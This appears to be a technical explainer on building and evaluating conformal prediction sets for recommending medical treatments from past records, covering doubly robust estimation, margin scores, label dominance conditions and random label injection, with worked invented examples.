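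*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) offers a more flexible model, in which the expert's choice can depend on the set in any way. It assumes only that the confidence level does not itself affect the choice. An expert who would pick B from {B, C} at 90% confidence would also pick B from {B, C} at 99%, other things being equal. To use such a model, researchers need records of people choosing from sets. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) uses such records to compare simulated experts with real ones on an image task. A hospital that has never shown its clinicians sets cannot make this comparison.

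### Estimating the propensity value

With real records, the analyst knows neither the expected outcomes nor the true propensities and has to estimate both. The revised version of the paper by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues gives an estimator that combines two models. One, m̂(x), predicts the average outcome of patients with characteristics x whose treatment was in their set. The other, ĝ(x), predicts the probability that such a patient's treatment was in the set. For n patients, the estimate is

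V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { m̂(Xᵢ) + [1{Aᵢ ∈ C(Xᵢ)} / ĝ(Xᵢ)] × [Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)] }.

The indicator 1{Aᵢ ∈ C(Xᵢ)} is one if patient i's actual treatment was in the set and zero otherwise. Each patient contributes a predicted outcome. Patients whose treatment was in the set also contribute a correction, the difference between their actual and predicted outcomes. Dividing by ĝ scales the correction up so these patients also represent similar patients who received other treatments.

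The method is "doubly robust", meaning that one of the two models can be wrong. For patients with characteristics x, the average error of the estimate is

[(ĝ(x) − g(x)) / ĝ(x)] × [m̂(x) − m(x)].

This is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. In the dose example, the true values are m = 6.71 and g = 0.9:

| Model for the outcome, m̂ | Model for the probability, ĝ | Average estimate |
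|---|---|---|
| 6.71 (right) | 0.6 (wrong) | 6.71 |
| 6.0 (wrong) | 0.9 (right) | 6.71 |
| 6.0 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) | 7.07 |

If the outcome model is right, the corrections average out to zero, and it doesn't matter how the analyst scales them. If the outcome model is wrong but the probabilities are right, the corrections are exactly the size needed to remove its error. If both are wrong, the estimate can exceed 7.0, the expected outcome of the best dose. Small errors in both cause little bias, because the bias depends on the product of the two errors. The paper also describes a targeted maximum likelihood version, which adjusts the outcome model before averaging and keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes.

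This protection is limited because m also depends on the propensities. m is the average expected outcome of the treatments in the set, weighted by how often clinicians prescribed each one in the past. Suppose an analyst predicts the outcome of every dose perfectly but wrongly believes that clinicians gave each of the three doses in the set to 20% of patients. Both models are then wrong, with m̂ at 6.27 instead of 6.71 and ĝ at 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the estimate is 6.93. An analyst can reduce this risk by fitting m directly to the outcomes of patients whose treatment was in their set.

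Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested the estimator in two simulations, each with 10,000 patients for training and 5,000 for testing. They made one or both models wrong by hiding information about a patient characteristic. The estimates stayed close to the true value when only one model was wrong. The first simulation was an easy test because, for sets built the same way, the uniform and propensity values were both 2.27, so errors in the prescribing shares could hardly matter. The second was more informative because the values were 1.99 and 2.24, although the wrong propensity model still included whether the hidden characteristic was positive or negative.

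The theory also requires g to stay above some fixed floor. If 90% of similar patients got a treatment in the set, each of them counts about 1.1 times in the correction, but if only 2% did, each counts 50 times. With 1,000 similar patients, the estimate would then rest on about 20 outcomes, and one unusual recovery could change it noticeably. The sets that depart most from current practice are therefore hard to value, and they may be the ones a hospital most wants to know about.

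The uniform and lowest-dose values demand even more data, because they require enough past patients on particular treatments in the set, whereas the propensity rule requires only enough across the whole set. For the lowest-dose rule in the example, only the tenth of patients who got the low dose contribute a correction, and each correction is multiplied by ten.

### Why there is no single best way to use a set

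The choice functions above describe what a clinician might do. Hullman and colleagues ask what a sensible person should do with a conformal prediction set, and conclude that the question often has no definite answer. They discuss sets of labels, such as diagnoses. In one of their examples, a doctor considers three possibilities, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the system returns {B, C} at 95% confidence. The main strategies they list lead to different beliefs:

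| How the doctor uses the set | Resulting beliefs or choice |
|---|---|
| Already knows exactly how patient features relate to diagnoses | The set adds nothing |
| Knows how often each diagnosis is right when the system shows {B, C} | Whatever that track record implies |
| Checks a prior judgement against the set | A 5%, B 63%, C 32% |
| Treats everything in the set as equally likely | A 0%, B 50%, C 50% |
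| Prepares for the worst possibility in the set | The action with the smallest worst-case loss |

They also describe doctors who extend the set to similar diagnoses, and doctors short of time who use it to decide which possibilities to investigate. The first two strategies in the table are ideal benchmarks that assume knowledge no real doctor has. Checking a prior judgement against the set rests on a mistake, because the 95% is marginal coverage and needn't apply to that particular set. Doctors who make this mistake, or who treat all the options as equally likely, can do worse than if they had ignored the set.

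Calibrated probabilities, by contrast, match how often each diagnosis turns out to be right. A doctor who has them, knows how bad each kind of error is and has no private information can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. A set doesn't give enough information for this calculation. The set {psoriasis, melanoma} is compatible with both a 90% and a 2% chance of melanoma, and the best action may differ between the two. Hullman and colleagues therefore argue that no procedure for using the set is best in general for someone who wants the best average result.

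Sets are more useful to a cautious person. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that preparing for the worst possibility in the set is optimal for someone who wants the strongest guarantee that holds with probability 1 − α. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) also shows that such a person loses nothing by working from a set alone, if its designer optimised it for that purpose.

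Preparing for the worst case in the set ignores every diagnosis outside it. Suppose the set is {eczema, psoriasis} with α = 0.1, and melanoma is excluded. Prescribing a cream has a loss of at most 2 for the two diagnoses in the set but 100 for melanoma, while a biopsy has a loss of 5 in every case. Considering only the set therefore favours the cream. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a penalty of α times the extra loss outside the set. The cream then scores 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.8, so the biopsy is preferred with a score of 5. Their rule minimises the worst expected loss compatible with the coverage level, but it assumes conditional rather than marginal coverage.

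Given a set of possible diagnoses, a doctor can usually judge how bad a wrong treatment would be, such as prescribing a cream for melanoma. A set of treatments, such as "drug 1, drug 2", doesn't show how much a patient would lose if drug 1 were optimal and the doctor chose drug 2. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) starts instead from a range of likely outcomes for each treatment. If the range is 3 to 10 for the high dose and 5 to 8 for the medium dose, a cautious clinician can choose the medium dose because its worst likely outcome is better.

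Hullman and colleagues don't take this as a reason to give up on sets, since people don't make ideal use of probabilities either. They recommend comparing how well people do with a set against how well each strategy would do, to find out which strategy people actually use.

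## How conformal policy learning builds the set

To calibrate without true labels, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use two models. One guesses each past patient's optimal treatment, and the other scores the guess.

### The algorithm

1. Divide the past patients into three groups. In the simulations of the paper's revised version, these hold 40%, 40% and 20% of the patients.
2. Use the first group to train a policy. The treatment it recommends for a patient is that patient's estimated label.
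3. Use the second group to train an outcome model μ̂(x, a), which predicts the average outcome of treatment a for patients with characteristics x. This gives the nonconformity score, the predicted outcome of the best other treatment minus that of a.
4. For each of the n patients in the third group, the calibration patients, compute the estimated label and its score.
5. Take the threshold from these scores as in ordinary split conformal prediction, at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom.
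6. For a new patient, score every treatment and keep those at or below the threshold.

The full algorithm also replaces some of the labels in step 4 with random treatments, which the next section covers.

Any method can supply the labels. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues mention standard policy learners, weighted mixtures of policies, and a foundation model that recommends treatments. In the first version's simulations, the labels came from a policy learner built on a linear model. The outcome model was a "super learner", which combines several kinds of model, such as random forests and boosted trees.

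The finished system consists of the outcome model and a single threshold. It doesn't use the labelling policy for new patients, so a patient's set can leave out the treatment that policy would recommend.

The first version of the paper keeps only treatments whose scores are strictly below the threshold. This matters only when scores are exactly tied, which can happen when a model gives many patients identical predictions. If every past and new patient's label had a score of −0.5, the threshold would be −0.5 and the strict rule would leave out every label.

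### The margin score

The score in step 3 is called a margin score. Take the patient from the dose example in the previous section, and suppose that the outcome model predicts the four expected outcomes correctly:

| Dose | Predicted outcome | Best other dose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| Medium | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Low | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Very high | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

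The top treatment's score is minus its lead over the runner-up. Every other treatment's score is its distance behind the top one. The set then depends on the threshold:

- At 0.5, the set is {medium, high}.
- At 2.0, it is {low, medium, high}. The low dose is exactly at the threshold, so the first version's strict rule would drop it.
- At −0.3, it is empty, which the revised version reads as full deferral.

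A threshold of zero or more therefore keeps every treatment whose predicted outcome is within that distance of the best. A negative threshold keeps the top treatment if its lead is large enough and otherwise keeps nothing. This patient's set is empty at −0.3 because the high dose leads by only 0.2.

Empty sets come from close calls, so it makes sense to leave those decisions to the clinician. But returning the full list is a crude way to do that. Here the close call is between the medium and high doses, yet the list also includes the very high dose, whose predicted outcome is three points worse.

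Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues base the score on a difference between treatments so that it reflects how treatments compare for one patient, not how healthy that patient is. Suppose the score were minus the predicted outcome, with a threshold of −5. A healthy patient with predictions of 9, 8 and 7 would get all three treatments, and a frail patient with predictions of 4, 2 and 1 would get none.

The margin score ignores how much evidence supports each prediction. Two patients with the same four predictions get the same set, even if the training data include thousands of patients like one of them and only three like the other.

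### Where larger sets come from

The threshold depends on how often, and by how much, the labels differ from the outcome model's top choice. Here are three calibration patients from a hypothetical group of nine:

| Predicted outcomes for treatments 1 to 4 | Outcome model's top choice | Estimated label | Score of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, 5.1, 3.0, 2.0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 4.0, 4.5, 3.2, 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
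| 5.0, 3.2, 4.0, 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |

Suppose the label matches the top choice for the other six patients, and the nine scores in order are −3.0, −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 1.8. With α = 0.2, ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.5. A new patient's set contains every treatment predicted to be within 0.5 of the best.

Suppose the labels always match the outcome model's top choice. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the definition of the score, not a published theorem. No calibration score can exceed zero, so the threshold can't either. Unless two treatments have exactly the same predicted outcome, only the top one can have a score of zero or less, so each set contains one treatment or none. With α = 0.1, about 90% of patients get a single recommendation. The other 10%, whose top treatment has the smallest lead over the next best, get an empty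 set, so the algorithm in effect acts as a deferral rule.

A set can therefore contain several treatments only if the two models disagree or randomness is added. Disagreements must affect more than roughly a share α of the calibration patients for the threshold to be positive. In the group of nine, one disagreement would have left the threshold at or below zero.

The choice of models is therefore very important. In the stroke trial that Bouvier and colleagues analysed, two methods gave opposite advice for at least 78% of patients. If a labelling policy and an outcome model disagreed that often about two treatments, at least about two thirds of patients would get both options at α = 0.1. Using the same records, two closely related methods might give nearly every patient a single recommendation.

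Step 4 also uses only the calibration patients' characteristics, not their treatments or outcomes. A hospital could therefore, in principle, calibrate on any number of similar patients, including those whose outcomes it never recorded. But calibration adds no new evidence about which treatments work. In ordinary conformal prediction, a confirmed diagnosis can reveal a model's mistake. Here, calibration can only show that two models disagree, so it can't reveal a mistake they share.

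### Covering the label is not covering an optimal treatment

If patients are exchangeable, the ranking argument guarantees only that the set contains the new patient's estimated label with probability at least 1 − α. In slides from June 2026, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues warn that covering this label is not the same as covering an optimal treatment.

In the earlier example of unrecorded frailty, a policy and an outcome model trained on the same records may both favour surgery for patients who would do better without it. When they agree, the set is {surgery}, which contains the label every time and looks certain but omits the better option.

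Accurate labels limit how often the set misses every optimal treatment, because this can happen only if the set misses the label or the label is wrong. If the labels are optimal for 95% of patients and α = 0.1, the set misses every optimal treatment for at most 10% + 5% = 15% of patients, so coverage is at least 85%. This is a weak guarantee, since a policy that recommended only the label would be right for 95%. To prove a stronger guarantee, we need to know how the labels' scores compare with those of the optimal treatments.

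### Comparing the two sets of scores

Let A* be a patient's optimal treatment, chosen at random if there are several. F(t) is the share of patients for whom A* has a score of at most t, and F̂(t) is the share whose estimated label has a score of at most t.

The set contains A* exactly when the score of A* is at or below the threshold q̂. The probability of this is E[F(q̂)], averaged over possible calibration samples. For the label, it is E[F̂(q̂)], which the ranking argument guarantees to be at least 1 − α. Since a set that contains A* contains at least one optimal treatment,

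coverage ≥ E[F(q̂)] ≥ 1 − α + E[F(q̂) − F̂(q̂)].

The last term corrects for using estimated labels. It is positive when optimal treatments pass the threshold more often than the labels do, in which case the sets have at least the coverage they were designed for, and negative when the labels pass more often. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023) proved the bound for classification in general in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, without making assumptions about the label errors.

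They also proved a nearly matching upper bound for data without tied scores, so a negative correction reflects a real loss of coverage for the true label rather than a cautious proof. When a patient has several optimal treatments, a set that misses the one picked at random as the true label may still contain another.

The correction can't be negative if the labels' scores have first-order stochastic dominance over those of the optimal treatments. This means that F̂(t) ≤ F(t) for every t, or, loosely, that the labels' scores are larger as a group. Consider five patients:

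| | Scores in order |
|---|---|
| Optimal treatments | −2.0, −1.0, −0.5, 0.3, 1.0 |
| Estimated labels | −1.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8, 2.0 |

Each score in the bottom row is at least as large as the one above it, so at least as many optimal treatments as labels pass at any cutoff. At 0.5, for example, four optimal treatments pass but only three labels do. This compares the two lists as a whole, so a patient's label may still score lower than that patient's optimal treatment.

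If the last label's score were 0.9 instead of 2.0, dominance would fail, because all five labels would pass a cutoff of 0.9 but only four optimal treatments would. The bound requires less than dominance, because the comparison has to hold only at the threshold, on average over calibration samples.

### The rank-preserving condition

Dominance would hold automatically if the outcome model were perfect. When the margin score uses the true expected outcomes, no treatment can score lower than an optimal one, so a bad label could never lower the scores. Real outcome models contain errors, but Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues state that the argument still works if the model ranks treatments correctly. This means that whenever one treatment is at least as good as another for a patient, its predicted outcome must be at least as high. The predicted values can be far off as long as their order is right,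 so predictions of 70, 30, 20 and 10 would suffice for the four doses.

If two treatments are equally good, each is at least as good as the other, so the condition requires their predictions to be exactly equal, which noisy estimates almost never are. In the invented clinic, drugs 1 and 2 both cure 60% of younger patients, so estimates of 61% and 59% violate the condition.

If the outcome model's top choice were always optimal, at least a share 1 − α of sets would contain an optimal treatment. At least that share contain the label and so are nonempty, and every nonempty set contains the top choice because it has the lowest score. But a policy that named only the top choice would then have 100% coverage without any calibration. Sets therefore aren't needed for coverage when this condition holds, although they could still reveal near-ties. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that the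 condition may be hard to justify or verify in practice.

### What research on noisy labels can and can't lend

Researchers had already studied conformal prediction with unreliable labels, mostly for tasks such as image recognition. According to Sesia and colleagues, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), an early analysis, showed that ordinary conformal sets remain valid but become larger than necessary under certain kinds of random labelling error.

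In an extreme case, annotators mislabel 10% of the calibration images at random, and the wrong labels all have higher scores than the correct ones. The wrong labels then fill the top tenth of the sorted list, so a 90% threshold falls at about the highest score of any correct label. The resulting sets contain the true label nearly every time.

Sesia and colleagues state conditions under which noise is harmless in this way. The main one is that, among cases with the same true label, labeling mistakes are unrelated to the case's characteristics. The model must also tend to give a label lower scores when that label is correct. If the pattern of mistakes is known, they can estimate the correction term and adjust the threshold to remove the excess coverage. On photographs with imperfect human labels, this gave smaller sets than standard conformal prediction while keeping the intended coverage.

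A treatment policy's mistakes don't meet these conditions. Suppose a policy at the invented clinic correctly recommends drug 3 to most older patients but mistakenly recommends drug 1 to the heavy ones. Its mistakes depend entirely on weight. An ordinary policy always gives the same label to patients with the same characteristics, so its mistakes can be unrelated to those characteristics only if all patients with a given optimal treatment get the same label. Any realistic policy breaks this condition because it is right for some of those patients and wrong for others. A random mixture of policies might meet the condition, but nothing ensures that it does.

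Estimating the pattern of mistakes would also require some patients whose optimal treatment is known. Other corrections have similar requirements. For systems that update their threshold as data arrive, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a correction that removes the coverage gap when the noise is uniform and its rate is known.

A closer precedent comes from causal inference. Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan (2023), in *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects*, built intervals for the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without a treatment. Like an optimal treatment, this difference is never observed, so they replaced it with an estimate computed from the patient's one recorded outcome and then calibrated as usual.

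Their main theorem, the source of the dominance argument, is that the intervals have the intended coverage at every error rate if the scores computed from the estimates dominate those that the true differences would give. They also proved a weaker result for scores that are more spread out without being larger throughout. It applies only to error rates below some limit, minus an allowance that shrinks as the calibration sample grows. The limit depends on the data and can be arbitrarily close to zero, so this result doesn't guarantee coverage at α = 0.1.

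Both versions of the paper by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues attribute a further condition to this theorem, second-order dominance of the true scores over the estimated ones. The current text of Alaa and colleagues doesn't include this condition, and it can't be sufficient. If every estimated score were 0.5 lower than the true one, the condition would hold, but the threshold would be too low at every error rate. The correction-term bound and the rank-preserving argument don't rely on the condition.

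Alaa and colleagues tested three ways to estimate the unseen difference. The X-learner fills in the missing outcome with a model's prediction. The inverse-propensity method reweights the recorded outcome by the probability of the treatment, and the doubly robust method combines predictions with reweighting. With a target of 90%, they found the following on two benchmark datasets with simulated outcomes, IHDP and the National Study of Learning Mindsets (NLSM):

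| Method | IHDP: coverage | IHDP: average length | NLSM: coverage | NLSM: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-learner | 83% | 4.4 | 89% | 1.8 |
| Doubly robust | 97% | 8.0 | 100% | 5.2 |
| Inverse propensity | 100% | 29.2 | 100% | 6.3 |

In these tests, the inverse-propensity and doubly robust scores tended to be larger than the true ones, so their intervals were longer and had more coverage than they needed. The X-learner's scores were too small, probably because a real difference between two outcomes includes the random variation in both, while the X-learner replaces one outcome with a smooth prediction. Its estimates therefore vary less than the true differences, and calibrating on them makes the model look more accurate than it is.

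### Labels that look too good

The same thing can happen with treatment labels. In the following invented population, each patient has one optimal treatment. The outcome model's top choice is optimal for 80% of patients. For the other 20%, the model ranks the optimal treatment below its top choice, with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 2. The calibration sample is very large and α is 0.1. The last column shows the set for the patient in the dose example.

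| Labels used for calibration | How often they differ from the top choice | Size of the gaps | Threshold | Coverage | Set for the dose patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimal treatments themselves | 20% | 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 90% | {medium, high} |
| Policy A | 30% | 0 to 3 | 2.0 | 100% | {low, medium, high} |
| Policy B | 11% | 0 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 81% | {high} |

Policy B's labels have lower scores than the optimal treatments do. At a threshold of 0.1, 90% of its labels pass but only 81% of the optimal treatments do, so the correction is minus nine percentage points. The outcome model's top choice alone is the optimal treatment 80% of the time, so calibration adds only one percentage point.

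To keep coverage at 90%, the labels must differ from the outcome model about as often as perfect labels would, or more often. This requirement is odd because analysts usually find agreement between two models reassuring. Perfect labels would differ from this outcome model for the fifth of patients it gets wrong. Policy B differs less often because it makes many of the same mistakes as the model.

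Models share mistakes when they use the same incomplete records or make the same simplifying assumptions. Training them on separate groups of patients, as in steps 2 and 3, keeps them from fitting the same chance patterns. It does not reduce bias from unmeasured confounding, which affects both groups alike.

A hospital can detect labels that fit the outcome model worse than random treatments do. It can score treatments drawn at random for the calibration patients and check whether the estimated labels give a higher threshold. Such labels make the sets too large, which is the less dangerous error. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues note that below the random threshold, harmless labels are hard to tell from labels that look too good, because the dividing line is the threshold that the unknown optimal treatments would give. Their remedy is to replace some of the labels with random treatments, to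 make the labels worse on purpose.

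## How randomness and the confidence level change the set

When the estimated labels have scores that are too low, the threshold is also too low, and the sets miss optimal treatments more often than α allows. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues counter this by adding noise. With probability r, the randomness level, their algorithm replaces a calibration patient's estimated label with a treatment drawn uniformly from all K treatments. Most random treatments suit a patient less well than a policy's recommendation does, so they have higher scores and raise the threshold.

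A random draw sometimes returns the label it was supposed to replace, so with four treatments and r = 0.4, only about 30% of the labels change.

### How the threshold rises

As before, F̂(t) is the share of estimated labels with a score of at most t. Let F_rd(t) be the same share for random treatments. After the replacements, the share of all labels with a score of at most t is

F̂ᵣ(t) = r F_rd(t) + (1 − r) F̂(t).

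With a large calibration group, the threshold is the value of t at which this share reaches 1 − α. Take α = 0.1 and the following invented shares:

| Share of scores up to: | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated labels (r = 0) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Random treatments (r = 1) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Mixture, r = 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mixture, r = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

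The share reaches 0.9 between 0.2 and 0.5 at r = 0, between 0.5 and 2.0 at r = 0.2, and between 2.0 and 3.0 at r = 0.4. The patient in the dose example has scores of −0.2 for the high dose, 0.2 for the medium, 2.0 for the low and 3.0 for the very high. This patient's set is therefore {medium, high} at r = 0 and r = 0.2, even though the threshold is higher at r = 0.2, and {low, medium, high} at r = 0.4. The low dose enters once r exceeds 1/3, and the very high dose once r exceeds 2/3.

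The revised paper proves that sets never shrink as r rises, provided that random treatments as a group score at least as high as the estimated labels. This result applies to the thresholds that very large samples would give. In a small sample, chance can lower the threshold even as r rises.

### How much randomness is enough

Policy B from the previous section shows what the noise is for. Its labels passed the threshold 90% of the time, but the optimal treatments passed only 81% of the time. Suppose that the share of random treatments scoring at most t in that population is 0.25 + 0.2t, for t between 0 and 3.75. With α still at 0.1, adding randomness has these effects:

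| r | Threshold | Coverage | Average set size (of 4) | Set for the dose patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 81% | 1.1 | {high} |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 87% | 1.5 | {medium, high} |
| 1/6 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.8 | {medium, high} |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 100% | 3.0 | {low, medium, high} |
| 1 | 3.25 | 100% | 3.6 | all four |

Here a sixth is exactly enough. The theorem in the revised paper says that such a minimum exists in general. It defines r̄ as the lowest r at which E[F(q̂ᵣ)] is at least 1 − α, where q̂ᵣ is the threshold at randomness level r and F is the share of optimal treatments that pass it. Any r above r̄ then gives coverage of at least 1 − α, and so does r = 1. Apart from a technical condition that rules out ties at the threshold, the theorem makes two assumptions:

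- F_rd(t) ≤ F̂(t) for every t. As a group, random treatments score at least as high as the estimated labels.
- F_rd(t) ≤ F(t) for every t. As a group, random treatments score at least as high as the optimal ones.

A hospital can check the assumption about estimated labels by scoring random treatments, as described earlier, but it can't check the assumption about optimal treatments. The second assumption requires only that the outcome model do no worse than chance at ranking the best treatments, but this must hold at every score. A model that is usually right can still fail at very high scores.

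Suppose the outcome model ranks the best of four drugs first for 70% of patients and last, by a wide margin, for the other 30%, perhaps because doctors gave that drug mainly to frail patients. At r = 1 and α = 0.1, the sets contain 3.6 drugs on average. If no set leaves out more than one drug, the sets for 40% of patients leave out the drug with the worst predicted outcome. If the 30% have the widest margins, they all fall within this 40%, and their sets leave out the best drug. Coverage is then only 70%, even though the average set contains 3.6 of the four drugs.

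In the related problem of predicting how much a treatment would change one person's outcome, assumptions of this kind can't hold for every population. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that no method can give informative intervals for this change with guaranteed coverage under the usual causal assumptions alone. Each patient's record lacks either the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it, so the change could be any number without contradicting the data. A method valid for every population must therefore include each number with probability of about 1 − α, and its intervals have infinite length on average.

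The score dominance that Alaa and colleagues rely on must therefore fail for some populations if the intervals are to be useful. Tao and colleagues simulated one such case, in which 90% of patients got the treatment and the random parts of the two outcomes were exact opposites. The doubly robust and inverse-propensity intervals had more coverage than they needed in the earlier benchmarks, but in this simulation their coverage fell well below target.

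This impossibility result doesn't transfer directly to treatment sets, because an optimal treatment depends only on average outcomes. Those can be learned from records under the three causal assumptions, whereas even a perfect trial can't show how an individual's outcomes would differ between treatments. The result is still a reason to treat dominance as a substantial claim about a particular population and model, and to ask for evidence of it.

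### What changed between the versions

The first version of the paper presents random labels as a way to guarantee marginal coverage. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues made the same claim in slides from June 2026, under the heading "Randomness injection enforces marginal coverage". The revised version, from October 2026, concludes that the conformal method can't formally guarantee marginal coverage for a fixed r.

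Between the two versions, the claim changed more than the mathematics. Both make the same two dominance assumptions, and in both the minimum r depends on the scores of the unknown optimal treatments. A hospital can't use a proof that some sufficient r exists to check whether its own choice of 0.2 is sufficient. The one exception is r = 1, which always suffices if the assumptions hold, but at that level the algorithm ignores the estimated labels.

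The first version gives the minimum as a formula:

r̄ = E[F̂(q̂) − F(q̂)] / E[F̂(q̂) − F_rd(q̂)].

The numerator is how much more often estimated labels pass the threshold than optimal treatments do, and the denominator is how much more often estimated labels pass than random treatments do. The formula comes from requiring optimal treatments to pass at least as often as the mixed labels, which is when the correction term of Sesia and colleagues stops being negative.

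The formula is circular because it has r on both sides: the threshold q̂ is computed from the mixed labels, so it depends on r. For Policy B, using the threshold at r = 0 would give (0.90 − 0.81)/(0.90 − 0.27), or about 0.14. This is less than the required one-sixth, and coverage would be 89%. The revised version avoids the circularity by defining r̄ as the lowest value that works.

The slides also state that coverage holds "iff" r reaches the minimum. The "only if" part is too strong when a patient has several optimal treatments, because a set that omits the one chosen as the true label may still contain another optimal treatment.

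### Randomness puts a floor under set size

The noise has a cost that follows directly from the mixture formula. A random treatment is equally likely to be any of the K options, so the probability that a patient's set contains it is the set's size divided by K. The average set size is therefore K × F_rd(q̂). At most all the estimated labels can pass the threshold. If they do, the random ones have to account for every miss, and a share α/r of them fail. The average size can't be lower than

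K(1 − α/r)

whenever r is larger than α, apart from small-sample variation.

With five treatments and α = 0.1, the floor on the average list length is 2.5 treatments at r = 0.2 and 4 at r = 0.5. Better models and more data can't lower it. Even if the records identified the best treatment for every patient with certainty, the average list would still contain four of the five treatments at r = 0.5.

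Apart from small-sample variation, the average size at r = 1 is exactly (1 − α)K. This is also the average size for the useless method described earlier, which returns the full list with probability 1 − α and an empty one otherwise. The sets at r = 1 can be better because they drop the treatments with the worst predictions. But they rule out very little, and r = 1 is the only setting for which the theorem removes all doubt about r.

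### Two controls, one threshold

α and r affect the sets only by moving the finished system's single threshold. They don't change the outcome model or the order in which treatments enter a set, and they can't raise the threshold for uncertain patients while lowering it for others.

Different settings can therefore produce identical systems. In the table of invented shares, each of these pairs gives a threshold of 0.5:

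| r | α | Nominal confidence, 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 40% |

All four give every patient the same set and have the same true coverage. The nominal confidence level therefore means little without r, and even with r it describes only the coverage of the mixed labels.

A hospital that wants larger sets can often lower α instead of adding randomness. For Policy B, α = 0.01 with no randomness gives a threshold of 1.0, the same as α = 0.1 with r = 1/6. The two settings differ in how open the hospital is about its target. With α = 0.01, it asks for 99% coverage of the labels in the hope of getting 90% for the optimal treatments, whereas r = 1/6 keeps the target at 90% and makes the labels worse.

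Randomness is necessary only for thresholds above the highest score of any estimated label. Suppose this score is 1.9 in the dose example. With r = 0, lowering α raises the threshold no higher than 1.9 until α is so small that the threshold jumps to infinity. The patient's set can therefore be {high}, {medium, high} or all four doses, but never {low, medium, high}, because the low dose has a score of 2.0. With r = 0.4, {low, medium, high} becomes possible.

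If the labelling policy always agrees with the outcome model's top choice, as in the previous section, its labels never score above zero, so changing α alone can't produce a shortlist of several treatments. Adding a little noise may not be enough either. With four treatments, r = 0.1 changes 7.5% of the labels. Since α = 0.1 allows the highest-scoring 10% to fall above the threshold, the threshold stays at or below zero until r exceeds about 0.13.

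If α is below 1/(n + 1), about 0.0005 for 2,000 calibration patients, the threshold is infinite and every patient gets the full list. As α rises, the threshold falls and eventually becomes negative, which leaves some patients with an empty set. At α = 1, every patient's set is empty. With the nine calibration patients from the previous section, α = 0.7 gives a threshold of −1.4, and the dose patient's set is empty.

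The revised version treats an empty set as the full list, so both extremes of α leave every decision to the clinician. Between those extremes, raising α first shortens the lists, then leaves the full choice to the clinician for more and more patients. The first version and the slides call α itself the confidence level, so a higher "confidence level" there means more misses.

### The first version's simulation

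Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of r on simulated patients with four recorded characteristics, two of which were irrelevant. There were five treatments. For some patients treatments 1 and 2 were optimal, and for the rest treatments 3 and 4 were. With 6,000 patients and α = 0.1, they compared three randomness levels with calibration on the true optimal treatments, which is possible only in a simulation:

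| Calibration labels | Average set size | Uniform set-policy value | Overall coverage | Coverage where 1 and 2 are optimal | Coverage where 3 and 4 are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 2.97 | 6.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Estimated, r = 0 | 2.57 | 7.17 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Estimated, r = 0.2 | 3.21 | 6.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Estimated, r = 0.5 | 3.96 | 5.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

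"Coverage" here means the average share of a patient's optimal treatments that the set includes. This is stricter than requiring the set to include at least one of them. Coverage is also the probability that the set contains an optimal treatment picked at random, so it equals E[F(q̂)] in the theorem. Without randomness, coverage was 0.85 rather than 0.90, so the labels overstated it by about five percentage points. The minimum r in this simulation was between 0 and 0.2.

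The result at r = 0 doesn't show whether the sets missed the paper's stated target. Each patient had two optimal treatments. The measure would be 0.85 if 70% of sets contained both and 30% contained one, in which case every set would contain at least one. It would also be 0.85 if 85% of sets contained both and 15% contained neither, in which case coverage in the usual sense would be only 85%. In the revised simulations, reported in a later section, the sets contain at least one optimal treatment more than 90% of the time even without randomness.

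The table also shows what the extra coverage cost. Multiplying the coverage by two gives the average number of optimal treatments in a set, and the rest of the set is inferior treatments:

| | True labels | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal treatments per set | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Inferior treatments per set | 1.17 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.5 added an average of 0.22 optimal and 1.17 inferior treatments to the set, or about five inferior treatments for each optimal one. At r = 0.5, inferior treatments made up more than half of the average set.

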